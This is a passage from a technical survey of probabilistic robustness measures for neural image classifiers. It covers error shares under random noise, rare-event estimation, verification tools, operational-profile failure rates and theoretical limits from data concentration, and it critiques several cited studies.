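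The error share of an input is the probability that a random perturbation causes an error:

s(x) = Pr over δ from p [ f(x + δ) ≠ y ],

where p is a probability distribution that the evaluator chooses, usually on the allowed region. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed this measure for two reasons. Once someone has found an error, a worst-case test can't tell a network that fails almost everywhere from one that almost never fails. And if there is no error, proving this for a large network can take too much computation.

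Many papers report one minus the error share and call it probabilistic robustness, but they define errors differently. Webb and colleagues compare the prediction on the perturbed input with the prediction on the starting input, while Wang and colleagues compare it with the true class. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) also uses the true class, and counts ties as errors.

### How the perturbation distribution changes the answer

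An error share means nothing without its distribution. The table gives the share for the two-input example under five distributions.

| Distribution of the perturbation (a, b) | Error share |
|---|---|
| Uniform over the square | 2.7% |
| Gaussian with the same variance | 4.0% |
| a and b always equal, uniform from −0.25 to 0.25 | 10% |
| One of the four corners, each equally likely | 25% |
| Uniform over the L2 disc of radius 0.25 | 0% |

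The Gaussian puts some of its draws outside the square, so strictly speaking it measures a different region.

With thousands of inputs, the choice matters far more. Suppose a score gives 3,072 inputs the same weight w, and the margin is half of what the budget ε can move. An attacker can cause an error easily, by lowering every input by slightly more than ε/2. Independent random changes mostly cancel out instead. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often they fail to. If n independent terms have mean zero and each lies in a range of width c, then

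Pr[ sum ≤ −t ] ≤ exp( −2t² / (nc²) ).

Here the sum has to fall by t = nwε/2, and each term ranges from −wε to wε, so c = 2wε. The exponent is then −n/8, and with 3,072 inputs the error share is at most e^(−384), or about 10^(−167). The exact share under uniform noise is 12.5% with two inputs and 0.25% with ten.

The share can be this small only if the score spreads its weight over many inputs and the noise changes them independently. If the score put all its weight on one input, the share would be 25% however many other inputs there were. It would also be 25% if the weights were equal but the noise shifted every input by the same random amount, as a change in brightness roughly does.

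Image classifiers seem to meet the first condition reasonably well. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to tell pairs of classes apart and attacked each image. For every image that had an adversarial example, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from an L2 ball whose radius was a multiple of the size of the smallest successful attack. The last three columns give the share of these images misclassified under at least one random perturbation. All figures are medians over pairs of classes, for test images.

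| Data set | Images with an adversarial example | Radius 2× | Radius 5× | Radius 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |

ImageNet photographs have about 49 times as many pixel values as CIFAR-10 pictures. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded against a ResNet-50 network on 94.2% of images. Random perturbations from a ball ten times as wide caused an error on only 2.5% of those.

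### Plain sampling

The simplest estimate of the share s is the fraction of N randomly drawn perturbations that cause errors. Its standard error is √(s(1 − s)/N), so with 1,000 draws, the estimate of 2.7% in the two-input example would have a standard error of about half a percentage point.

If none of the draws causes an error, the share s could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no errors in N independent draws is (1 − s)^N, which equals 5% when s is about 3/N. An evaluator who sees no errors in 10,000 draws can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share is below 0.03%. Estimating a share of one in a million with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 million draws.

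Estimating the average share over a data set takes far fewer random perturbations per image than estimating the share for each image. Wang and colleagues found that one per image is often enough, because the errors in the individual estimates cancel and a few fragile images usually account for most of the average. With 10,000 images and an average share of 8%, one random perturbation per image gives a standard error of about 0.27 percentage points.

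Some papers instead count an image as vulnerable if any of N random perturbations fools the classifier, as Sutton and colleagues did with N = 2,000. In *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021) prove that the resulting figure is at least the average error share and at most the adversarial risk, and that it never falls as N grows. In the two-input example, the error share is 2.7%, but 100 random draws find an error 93% of the time. A "random attack" success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives N.

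### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues estimate very small shares with adaptive multilevel splitting, an established method for rare events that writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. In the two-input example, 10% of the square has a margin below 0.187, and 26.7% of that part has a margin below zero. Multiplying the two gives 2.7% again. The general procedure for uniform perturbations, keeping a tenth of the points each time, is:

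1. Draw N random points from the allowed region and compute the margin at each.
2. Set a threshold so that a tenth of the points have margins below it.
3. Discard the other points and refill the set to N by copying the survivors at random.
4. Move each copy through a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the region or raises the margin above the threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new points until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the fractions kept.

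Estimating a share of one in a million takes six rounds. If the moves in step 4 made the copies fully independent, 1,000 points would give a standard error of about 23% of the share. With 100 moves per copy, the estimate takes about half a million evaluations of the network, while plain sampling would need about 18.5 million for the same precision. A share as small as e^(−384) can still be estimated in about 167 rounds, though the estimate would typically be wrong by a factor of about three.

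If the region contains no errors, the threshold never reaches zero and the basic method runs forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. That zero is a statistical conclusion, and it can be wrong in the same way as a gradient attack. Suppose the points with the lowest margins in an early round all lie around a dip in the margin that never quite reaches zero, while the errors occupy a tiny area elsewhere. The surviving points then gather in the dip, and small steps may never move them out.

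Splitting needs only the network's outputs. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits Tit and colleagues (2023) with more efficient estimators for evaluators who can also access the network's internals. These use gradients to guide the sampling towards errors, whereas Webb's version proposes steps without that guidance and has to reject many of them.

### Adversarial hardness

An evaluator may only need to know whether the error share is below some limit. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a program that tests this. The user chooses a limit θ, a tolerance η and an allowed failure rate. If that rate is 1%, PROVERO returns "yes" with at least 99% probability when the share is at most θ, and "no" with at least 99% probability when it is above θ + η. Either result is acceptable when the share is between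 these two values.

PROVERO saves samples by first checking whether the share of perturbations that cause errors is far from the limit, which takes fewer draws than deciding a close case. If the limit is 10% and the true share is 30%, a few thousand draws are enough. Baluta and colleagues give a case like this that takes 4,246 draws, compared with more than 55 million for a standard formula that fixes the number in advance.

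In MNIST tests with a limit of 0.01% and a tolerance of 0.1%, PROVERO used 80,424 draws per image on average, 687 times fewer than the formula requires. But the formula is a poor baseline because it ignores how small the share is. An exact binomial calculation shows that 11,000 draws give the same guarantee if the evaluator answers "yes" when at most four of the draws cause errors.

Baluta and colleagues define an image's adversarial hardness as the largest budget at which PROVERO still certifies a very low error share, which they set at 0.1%. In the two-input example, the hardness is an L∞ budget of about 0.208, just above the distance of 0.2 to the nearest error. In the equal-weight example with 3,072 inputs, the hardness is about 31 times the distance to the nearest error.

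The study compared hardness with the smallest perturbations that two attacks found, on 38 networks for MNIST and ImageNet, using 25 images per network. The average correlation was 0.858 for PGD in L∞ and 0.844 for the Carlini-Wagner attack in L2, but it was as low as 0.39 for individual networks. The study therefore suggests using hardness to compare networks without relying on any attack.

The correlations don't quite support that use, because they compare different images within one network. An image with a large margin tends to score well on both measures, whatever the network, but two networks can still rank in opposite orders on the two measures. For example, a second two-input classifier with score 0.21 + a has its nearest error at 0.21, slightly further away than the first classifier's 0.2, but it misclassifies 8% of the square instead of 2.7%. Baluta and colleagues draw a similar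 pair of classifiers and point out that the one that misclassifies the smaller share of perturbations is the better base for randomised smoothing.

### Adversarial sparsity

The error share is often too small to estimate for every image in a test set. In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2023) instead restrict an attack and measure how loose the restriction must be for the attack to succeed. They call this measure adversarial sparsity, and a higher value means that errors are harder to find.

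The L2 measurement starts from a random direction and runs PGD only on full-size perturbations within a certain angle of it. A binary search finds the smallest angle at which the attack succeeds, and the sparsity is the average of these angles over 100 directions. The L∞ measurement starts from a random corner of the allowed region and counts how many randomly chosen pixel values PGD has to control to cause an error. In the equal-weight example, that would be about 1,536 of the 3,072 values, a usable number even though the share of perturbations that cause errors is below 10^(−166).

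The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, at an L2 budget of 0.5 and an L∞ budget of 8/255. Sparsity is in radians for L2 and in pixel values for L∞. In the last two rows, the L2 and L∞ results come from separate networks, each trained against perturbations in that norm.

| Network | L∞ robust accuracy | L∞ sparsity | L2 sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, undefended | 0% | 56.8 | 0.180 |
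| The same with JPEG compression | 0% | 80.9 | 0.161 |
| The same with spatial smoothing | 0% | 77.7 | 0.147 |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 47.2% | 277 | 0.553 |
| WideResNet-70-16, adversarially trained | 65.8% | 202 | 0.545 |

JPEG compression and smoothing are old defences that strong attacks reduced to zero accuracy. Olivier and Raj conclude from the higher L∞ sparsity that these defences do remove some perturbations. They may be right, but any weakness in the attack also raises measured sparsity. The evidence is mixed, because they took steps to get usable gradients through both defences, but L2 sparsity fell.

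In the last two rows, the more accurate network has lower sparsity. This is possible because Olivier and Raj measured sparsity only on images for which an attack had succeeded, and those images differ between the networks. They suggest that better training removes the errors around images that had few, which leaves the images with more errors in the average. Measuring both networks on the images where both fail would remove this effect.

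Sparsity also isn't a reliable guide to the share of perturbations that cause errors. Olivier and Raj mention the case in which every perturbation that brightens one particular pixel value causes an error. Half of all corners then cause errors. From the other half, the attack needs control of that one value, and if it gains control of values in random order, it reaches that one after about 1,536 others on average. Averaged over both halves, the sparsity is about 768, nearly three times that of the adversarially trained ResNet-18, even though half of all corners cause errors.

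For L2, sparsity has a simpler interpretation if the decision boundary is flat. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost parallel to a flat boundary, so if the boundary lies at distance d, the attack has to turn by an angle whose sine is about d/ε. The undefended network's 0.180 corresponds to a boundary about 0.09 away. In this case, sparsity gives no information beyond the minimum distance.

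### From errors in noise to the nearest error

A flat boundary also gives an exact relation between random errors and the nearest one. Suppose the boundary is at L2 distance d, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ changes each pixel value independently. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of pixels, so the error rate is

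μ = Φ(−d/σ), which gives d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, take the case of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is much further from the original, at 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54. In three dimensions it would be only 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

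Ford and colleagues tested whether several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks behave like this. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most images were close to the line that the formula predicts. An adversarially trained network departed from it the most, and its nearest errors were further away than predicted.

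Individual images can be far from the formula's prediction. With noise of σ = 0.08, the model labelled one ImageNet photograph of a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. PGD aimed at that class found one at 0.189. But an attack that could choose any wrong class got the model to label the image "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, since the error rate for one wrong class does not limit how close the others are.

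The formula is also wrong far from the image. If the boundary were flat, 2,000 draws from a ball whose radius is ten times the distance to the nearest error should find an error for about 3 in 100,000 CIFAR-10 images, but Sutton and colleagues found one for 40.6% of vulnerable images. Either the boundaries curve towards the image or the attack missed errors closer to it, and both seem likely.

For a decision boundary of any shape, if Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ around an image causes errors at a rate μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). Ford and colleagues derive this bound from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. The distance equals the bound when the boundary is flat. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves a similar result for data spread over a high-dimensional sphere. For three networks trained on such data, the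 distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum possible at their error rates.

These results are useful for checking published defences. Testing with noise needs no gradients, so it can reveal errors in a defence that stops PGD merely by hiding its gradients. If a network has a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of its noisy images must have an error within 0.23, so an evaluation that finds such errors for fewer than half has missed some. But a low error rate in noise doesn't rule out an error very close to the image, as the equal-weight example shows.

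### How typical are the errors that attacks find?

Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, asked whether a successful attack can show anything about how random perturbations of the same size affect a model. The method biases the noise along v, the attack's perturbation scaled to length one, by drawing a Gaussian vector with mean κv and variance 1 in every coordinate. It then rescales the vector to the size of the attack's perturbation and checks the model's prediction. The directional perturbation risk is the error rate over 256 such draws.

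The concentration parameter κ sets the strength of the bias. At κ = 0 the noise has no preferred direction, and as κ grows the noise approaches the attack. The random part of the vector has length close to √D, where D is the number of pixel values. For ImageNet, D is 150,528 and √D is 388, so a κ much smaller than 388 leaves most of the vector random. Rossolini uses D^(1/4) as a reference value for κ, which is about 20 for ImageNet and 7 for CIFAR-10.

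The next table gives results at that reference value for 2,000 ImageNet images and an L∞ budget of 4/255. All the networks are standard, with no robustness training. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the average directional risk. DN is Rossolini's own attack, which averages gradients over noisy copies at each step to find errors that survive noise.

| Network | 20-step PGD | FGSM | DN |
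|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100% / 1.5% | 92.9% / 9.4% | 99.0% / 10.6% |
| VGG-16 | 99.9% / 1.9% | 97.7% / 13.0% | 99.5% / 14.8% |
| WideResNet-101 | 99.9% / 1.1% | 87.1% / 6.1% | 97.3% / 7.2% |
| ViT-B | 99.7% / 0.9% | 64.5% / 4.5% | 78.2% / 4.5% |

On ResNet-50, PGD causes an error on every image, but noise biased towards the PGD direction causes an error only 1.5% of the time. Noise biased towards the FGSM direction causes six times as many errors, even though FGSM itself succeeds on fewer images. To reach an average risk of 25%, κ has to be 244 for PGD, 52 for FGSM and 41 for DN.

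CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. On a ResNet-32 at 8/255, PGD had a success rate of 100% and a directional risk of 3.2%, while FGSM had a success rate of 73.7% and a directional risk of 10%. Rossolini concludes that strong attacks mostly find narrow, atypical failures, and that FGSM can be more informative about random perturbations.

The gap between success and directional risk is convincing, but the explanation for it is less convincing. In L2, the reference noise is about 5% of the attack's perturbation plus a random perturbation of nearly full size. Directional risk therefore mostly measures whether a small step in the attack's direction is enough to cause an error. FGSM follows the gradient at the starting input, which is the best direction for a small step. PGD also follows the gradient at later points, so its final direction may work less well for a small step, even if there are many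 errors around its endpoint.

The method of drawing noise in L∞ exaggerates the effect. Rossolini rescales each vector until its largest entry equals the budget. Among 150,528 Gaussian entries, the largest is typically about 4.6 times the standard deviation, so most pixel values change by only about a fifth of the budget. FGSM changes nearly all of them by the full amount. The L2 sampling doesn't have this problem, and the difference between the attacks is smaller there. At an L2 budget of 1.0 on ResNet-50, the directional risk was 5.3% for PGD and 11.7% for FGSM.

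The risk at the reference value also differs from the share of errors under ordinary noise. The component of unbiased noise along v has a standard deviation of 1, so a bias of 20 is 20 standard deviations from the mean. Rossolini supports the reference value with a rank correlation, which shows that images that are fragile under unbiased noise also tend to be fragile under slightly biased noise. The correlation is still fairly high at the reference value but is already falling fast. Rossolini also says the conclusions do not depend on that exact value.

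Comparing the attacks with unbiased noise supports the main finding. Rossolini drew up to 700,000 uniform perturbations per image and counted an image as misclassified if any of them caused an error. The share of images misclassified this way stayed far below the attacks' success rates except at large budgets. If one in a million allowed perturbations caused an error, 700,000 draws would have about an even chance of including one.

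The images most at risk from slightly biased noise were mainly those the network already classified with low confidence. Ozbulak and colleagues found the same for images that are easy to attack by transfer. Confidence may be a reasonable guide to whether noise will cause an error, even though it is a poor guide to whether an adversarial example exists.

PGD's errors still matter, because an attacker who can choose the perturbation needs only one that causes an error, however narrow the region around it. The experiment also doesn't show how the remaining errors of adversarially trained networks are distributed, which may be quite different.

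### Training against worst-case and random perturbations

Evaluators have more reason to measure both worst-case robustness and robustness to random perturbations if the two measures often rank networks differently. *PRBench* is the largest comparison so far, with 229 networks, seven data sets, ten architectures and 13 training methods. In it, Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training usually improves both kinds of robustness, and in most cases it did better on random perturbations than methods designed for them. Networks trained with those methods were more accurate on unmodified images and had smaller gaps between training and test results, but were much less robust in the worst case.

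Wang and colleagues showed the asymmetry in an earlier and much smaller experiment. They trained CIFAR-10 networks in four ways and tested each on unmodified images, on uniform noise in two ranges (about 8/255 and about three times that), and on a seven-step PGD attack. The table gives test accuracy.

| Training | Unmodified | Small noise | Large noise | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 89.4% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
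| With small noise | 92.2% | 92.4% | 76.0% | 0.2% |
| With large noise | 87.9% | 88.1% | 89.9% | 3.0% |
| With PGD examples | 88.1% | 88.1% | 86.1% | 40.1% |

Training on noise barely improved accuracy under the attack, while training on the attack raised accuracy under large noise from 57.6% to 86.1%. Unlike in most of *PRBench*, training on noise still gave accuracy three to four points higher under noise. At the smaller range, this gap exists entirely because the PGD-trained network makes more mistakes on unmodified images; adding noise did not lower its accuracy. A benchmark that measured only the accuracy lost to noise would rank the two networks about equally, so the choice of denominator may explain some of the disagreement with *PRBench*.

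### When to use each figure

If someone can choose the perturbation, the worst case is the right measure. An attacker with access to the network, or to a similar one, can search for an error instead of drawing perturbations at random. In the equal-weight example, an error share of 10^(−167) would not protect the network against such a search.

If an attacker can only submit random perturbations and gets no feedback to guide a search, the share of perturbations that cause errors and the number of attempts determine the risk. But gradient-free attacks such as Square Attack succeed using only a network's outputs, so an evaluator who estimates risk this way should be sure that the attacker doesn't see those outputs.

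For sensor noise and other disturbances that nobody controls, the error share is more informative than a worst-case figure, which can give the better score to the network that makes more errors. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network that reads medical scans from imperfect equipment. One network might have no errors within the budget on 80% of scans but fail half the time in noise on the other 20%, which makes it wrong on 10% of noisy scans overall. A second network that is right on 95% of noisy scans would misdiagnose half as many patients, even if almost every scan had an adversarial example within the budget.

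The acceptable share depends on how often the system runs. At a share of one in a million, a fleet of cameras that classifies a billion images would make about 1,000 errors. Plain sampling with a few thousand draws per image can't distinguish such a share from zero, so an evaluator with a strict limit needs splitting or a very large number of images.

The noise in the test should also resemble the noise the network will encounter in use. Wang and colleagues argue that the test noise has to cover every perturbation of concern but need not be an exact model. On MNIST, a network trained with Cauchy noise, which includes occasional very large changes, also did reasonably well under uniform noise. But both kinds of noise change each pixel independently. Fog, blur and changes in lighting alter many pixels together, so the evaluator should test these with recorded or simulated examples.

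## Weighting errors by how likely the inputs are

An error share describes the perturbations around one starting input. To predict how often a system will fail, an evaluator also needs to know how often the system will receive inputs like that one. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier gets 0.1% of daylight pictures wrong and 50% of pictures of snow-covered signs. If one picture in a thousand shows a snow-covered sign and the rest are daylight pictures, the classifier will misclassify about 999 daylight pictures and 500 snowy ones out of a million. In a city where it never snows, its weakness on snow-covered signs would cause no failures.

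The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that a system will meet in use. If Op(x) is its density and c(x) is the true class of x, the expected failure rate is

λ = ∫ 1{f(x) ≠ c(x)} Op(x) dx.

Weighting each error by how likely its input is in real use gives the ordinary error rate. Adversarial risk can use the same distribution for its starting inputs, but it doesn't weight the altered inputs by how likely they are.

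Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, cite a 1984 study in which about a third of the bugs in some software systems would take 5,000 years of normal use to appear. They propose, but don't test, a search for "operational" adversarial examples, which are errors at inputs that users are fairly likely to supply. The search would start from likely inputs and use the gradient of the loss, but make only realistic changes.

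### Estimating the failure rate cell by cell

In Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, the failure rate is a sum over small pieces of the input space:

1. Find the smallest L∞ distance between two data points with different labels, and cut the input space into cells slightly narrower than that. No cell then contains data from two classes.
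2. Estimate the probability Op_i that an input falls in cell i.
3. Give each cell a label and estimate its error share λ_i.
4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the products: λ = Σ Op_i λ_i.

If the traffic-sign example had just two cells, the sum would be 0.999 × 0.1% + 0.001 × 50%, or 0.15%. A plain average of the two error shares would be 25%.

Step 2 uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bump, such as a Gaussian curve, on every data point and averages the bumps. In step 3, a cell that contains data takes the label of its data. An empty cell takes the class the network predicts for most random points in the cell. If later data put two classes in one cell, the method sets that cell's error share to 1.

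The table shows the results. The first three data sets consist of points in a square, and the first of these comes from a challenge posed by Siemens Mobility.

| Data | Test error | Plain average over cells | Weighted by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse synthetic points | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense synthetic points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
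| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

In the Siemens data, errors tend to occur near the middle of the square, where inputs are also most likely, so weighting raises the estimate. On MNIST, weighting cuts the estimate to about a third.

The low figures for the first three data sets are hard to accept. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data are a random sample from the operational profile. If so, the test error already estimates λ, and the weighted figure should be close to it. On the sparse data, the weighted figure is almost ten times lower than the test error, which can't be chance unless the test set was tiny. They attribute the low figures to the networks' robustness, but robustness to small changes can't make λ lower than the true error rate.

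The rule for empty cells is a more likely cause. If the network gets a whole empty cell wrong, its vote becomes the label and the cell counts as error-free. The method rules this case out by assuming that the network beats random guessing in every cell. The sparse data have 62,500 cells, most of them probably empty.

The paper's upper confidence limits also look too low. For the Siemens data, the limit is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The paper's formula gives this limit only if the column labelled "variance" holds standard deviations. If it holds variances, the limit should be about 0.9%.

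The formula also treats the estimates for different cells as independent, but neighbouring cells have almost the same error because the Gaussian bumps had a standard deviation of 0.2, or 50 cell widths. Bumps this wide also extend past the edge of the square. If the data were spread evenly across the square, about 29% of the estimated probability would lie outside it, and the published formulas don't correct for this.

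### Extending the method to images

For images, there are far too many cells. Splitting the range of each CIFAR-10 pixel value in two would already give 2^3,072 cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and can turn them back into an image. They used 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and estimated the profile in this compressed space.

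They kept only the most likely cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. They then estimated error shares in the pixel regions around images from those cells. At 6.74 seconds per cell, the CIFAR-10 estimate takes about 43 hours if a computer processes the cells one at a time.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) instead picks data points at random, measures the error share around each, and weights it by the estimated density. This seems to count the profile twice, because likely inputs already appear more often in the data. Suppose two regions of equal size receive 90% and 10% of the inputs and have error shares of 1% and 20%. The true failure rate is 2.9%, but sampling data points and then weighting them by density gives 1.2%. If the data come from the profile, the unweighted average,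 which the paper reports for comparison, is the better estimate.

Dong and colleagues' case studies also compare ordinary with adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 and for a simulated underwater vehicle. For a real ground vehicle recognising traffic signs, it cut the detector's mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that such a large loss of accuracy can make a system less reliable overall.

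The data may also misrepresent the profile, because developers usually collect similar numbers of images for each class, while a vehicle may see far more of one sign than another. Recordings from actual use can correct this without labels. The method's assumption that inputs are spread evenly within each cell is harder to fix, because it doesn't hold for fog or changes in lighting.

### How the choice of example changes its density

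If an evaluator ignores adversarial examples that are too unlikely to occur, the result can depend on which example the attack returns. In the two-input example, suppose that the density of real inputs is a Gaussian centred on the starting input, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in each direction. The density at L2 distance r from the starting input is then exp(−r²/0.045) times the density at the starting input.

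The nearest boundary point in L2, (−0.24, −0.08), has 24% of the starting input's density, and DeepFool's final point, slightly past the boundary, has 23%. The highest-loss corner at an L∞ budget of 0.25, (−0.25, −0.25), has 6%. If the evaluator discards errors with less than 10% of the starting input's density, the nearest error is kept and the corner is discarded. The same input therefore counts as vulnerable after a minimum-norm attack and as robust after a loss-maximising one.

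To avoid this, the attack should search for the most likely error in the allowed region. In this example, that is the error nearest to the starting input in L2, but only because the density peaks at the starting input. If the density peaked at the corner instead, the corner would have 16 times the starting input's density.

If the true class is the same everywhere, the classifier gets 4.6% of inputs from the original Gaussian wrong. This failure rate doesn't depend on any attack, and even the density of the most likely error doesn't measure it.

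An attack that replaces test inputs with adversarial examples changes the distribution of the test set. *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (2019) shows how to correct for this change with weights. In its example, the attack moves three inputs, each with probability 1/16, to the same misclassified point, which then has probability 3/16. A weight of 1/3 restores the point's original probability of 1/16. For images, these probabilities are hard to know.

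### Whether adversarial images are unlikely

*PixelDefend* (2017) tested whether adversarial examples lie in low-probability regions. The paper trained a PixelCNN on CIFAR-10 and compared each image's likelihood with those of the training images. A PixelCNN is a network that computes an image's likelihood by predicting each pixel from the ones before it. By this measure, unmodified test images looked much like a new sample from the training distribution. Adversarial examples from several attacks, including FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, had clearly lower likelihoods.

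Uesato and colleagues confirmed this for attacks that don't use the PixelCNN. They then ran an attack that optimized for both misclassification and high likelihood, and it found misclassified images with higher likelihoods than the originals. The low likelihoods in the first experiment therefore reflect how the usual attacks search, and aren't evidence that likely regions are free of errors.

*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) discusses similar evidence from artificial data in which two classes lie on concentric spheres. An attack restricted to a sphere, where the data are dense, still found errors. But it also cites a study in which a classifier based on a density model detected targeted adversarial examples on MNIST by their low density.

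*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn et al., 2023) reviews several studies that commonly found adversarial examples in low-density regions, where networks have few training examples to learn from. These results are compatible with finding errors on likely inputs too, since errors may be more frequent in low-density regions without being confined to them.

A density model can also be badly wrong in places that hardly affect its overall fit. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) constructs a nearly optimal model that an attacker can fool without lowering the likelihood. The construction relies on how fast volume grows with radius in high dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball with a 1% larger radius has about 19 trillion times the volume. A class spread over the larger ball has such low density at each point that a tiny amount of probability misplaced in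 the smaller ball can outweigh it.

Evaluators also can't use the compressed profile from Zhao and colleagues to judge which of two adversarial examples for the same image is more realistic. The profile assigns a density to a cleaned-up version of each image and treats all small pixel perturbations of that version as equally likely.

### Attackers need not follow the profile

An attacker can submit an input that ordinary users would supply once in 5,000 years. Weighting errors by the profile would give almost no weight to the error that the attacker uses. Zhao and colleagues accept this limit in their paper on operational adversarial examples and consider only natural disturbances, because attackers' behaviour is hard to predict with a probability distribution.

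The profile is still the right tool for reliability, which concerns unintended failures, but security concerns failures that someone tries to cause. Suppose attackers supply a share q of the inputs and succeed whenever the allowed region contains an error. The overall failure rate is then (1 − q)λ + qR, where R is the adversarial risk. If λ is 1% and R is 40%, the overall rate is 1.04% when q is 0.1% and 4.9% when q is 10%.

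But attackers can change q at any time, choose starting inputs that are easier to attack than average, and aim for the most harmful mistakes. An evaluator should therefore report λ and R separately, since a combined figure would be out of date as soon as attackers changed their behaviour.

### Limits that follow from the data distribution

Some theorems use the input distribution to prove a limit on how robust any classifier can be. Their proofs start with the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong and derive how much of the distribution must lie close to that set.

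Diochnos and colleagues prove such a limit for strings of n independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, using the error-region definition. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share μ of strings, where μ is at most one half. An attacker can raise its error to any μ′ of at least one half by flipping at most

√(n ln(1/μ) / 2) + √(n ln(1/(1 − μ′)) / 2)

bits in each string. To go from 1% to 99%, each term is about 1.52√n, so 3.04√n flips are enough. This is 304 flips for a string of 10,000 bits, or about 3% of the string. For 100 bits it is 30 flips, which is hardly a small change.

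The square root comes from the standard deviation of the number of ones in a random string, which is √n/2. Suppose the classifier is wrong on the 1% of strings with the fewest ones. These lie at least 2.33 standard deviations below the average, and 99% of all strings lie at most 2.33 standard deviations above it. An attacker can therefore move 99% of strings into the error set by turning at most about 2.33√n ones into zeros, which is 4.65 standard deviations.

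An isoperimetric inequality shows that no other error set of the same probability is harder to reach, so Diochnos and colleagues give a limit of 2.34√n for large n.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument to every distribution that has concentration of measure, meaning that almost all inputs are close to any set containing half of the probability. Once an attacker can change inputs enough to cause errors on half of the distribution, a further increase in the allowed change lets the attacker cause errors on nearly all of it.

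Uniform distributions on high-dimensional spheres and cubes have this property. So does any distribution with many independent components, if a perturbation's size is measured by the number of components it changes. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether images have the property. These results also apply only to classifiers that already make some errors.

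### Class density

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, derive a limit from how tightly a class is packed. Their inputs lie in the cube of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest density of a class, on a scale where a uniform distribution over the cube has density 1. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class, then a random input from the class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with probability at least

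1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

For a class spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and the formula gives 93% at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. Real classes occupy much less of the cube. If each of the 3,072 pixel values were confined to 99.9% of its range, the class would fit into 4.6% of the cube. U would then be at least 21.6, and the formula would give an uninformative negative number.

At an L∞ distance of 8/255, the formula gives a negative value even when U is 1. A sharper version gives about 23% for 1,000 classes that are each spread evenly over a separate thousandth of the cube, but no image class is spread out like that.

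Shafahi and colleagues also show that higher resolution doesn't by itself make robust classification harder. Replacing each MNIST pixel with a block of four identical pixels doubles both the L2 norm of the image and the L2 perturbation needed to fool the best possible classifier.

In their experiments, CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to attack than networks for these enlarged digits, although both kinds of image have almost the same number of pixel values. They attribute this at least partly to the lower density of CIFAR-10's more varied classes. But the experiment compares particular networks, so it can't show whether the difference comes from a limit set by the data or a weakness in training. They add that nobody can know the exact limits for real images.

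Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, reverse the argument. They scale inputs to lie in a ball of radius 1 and suppose that some classifier has an adversarial risk of at most δ at an L2 budget of ε. At least one class must then have a share 1 − δ of its probability in a set whose volume is at most e^(−nε) times the volume that the classifier assigns to that class, where n is the input dimension. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, this factor is about 5 × 10^(−14). People recognise images despite small changes, so Pal and colleagues infer that image classes may well be this concentrated.

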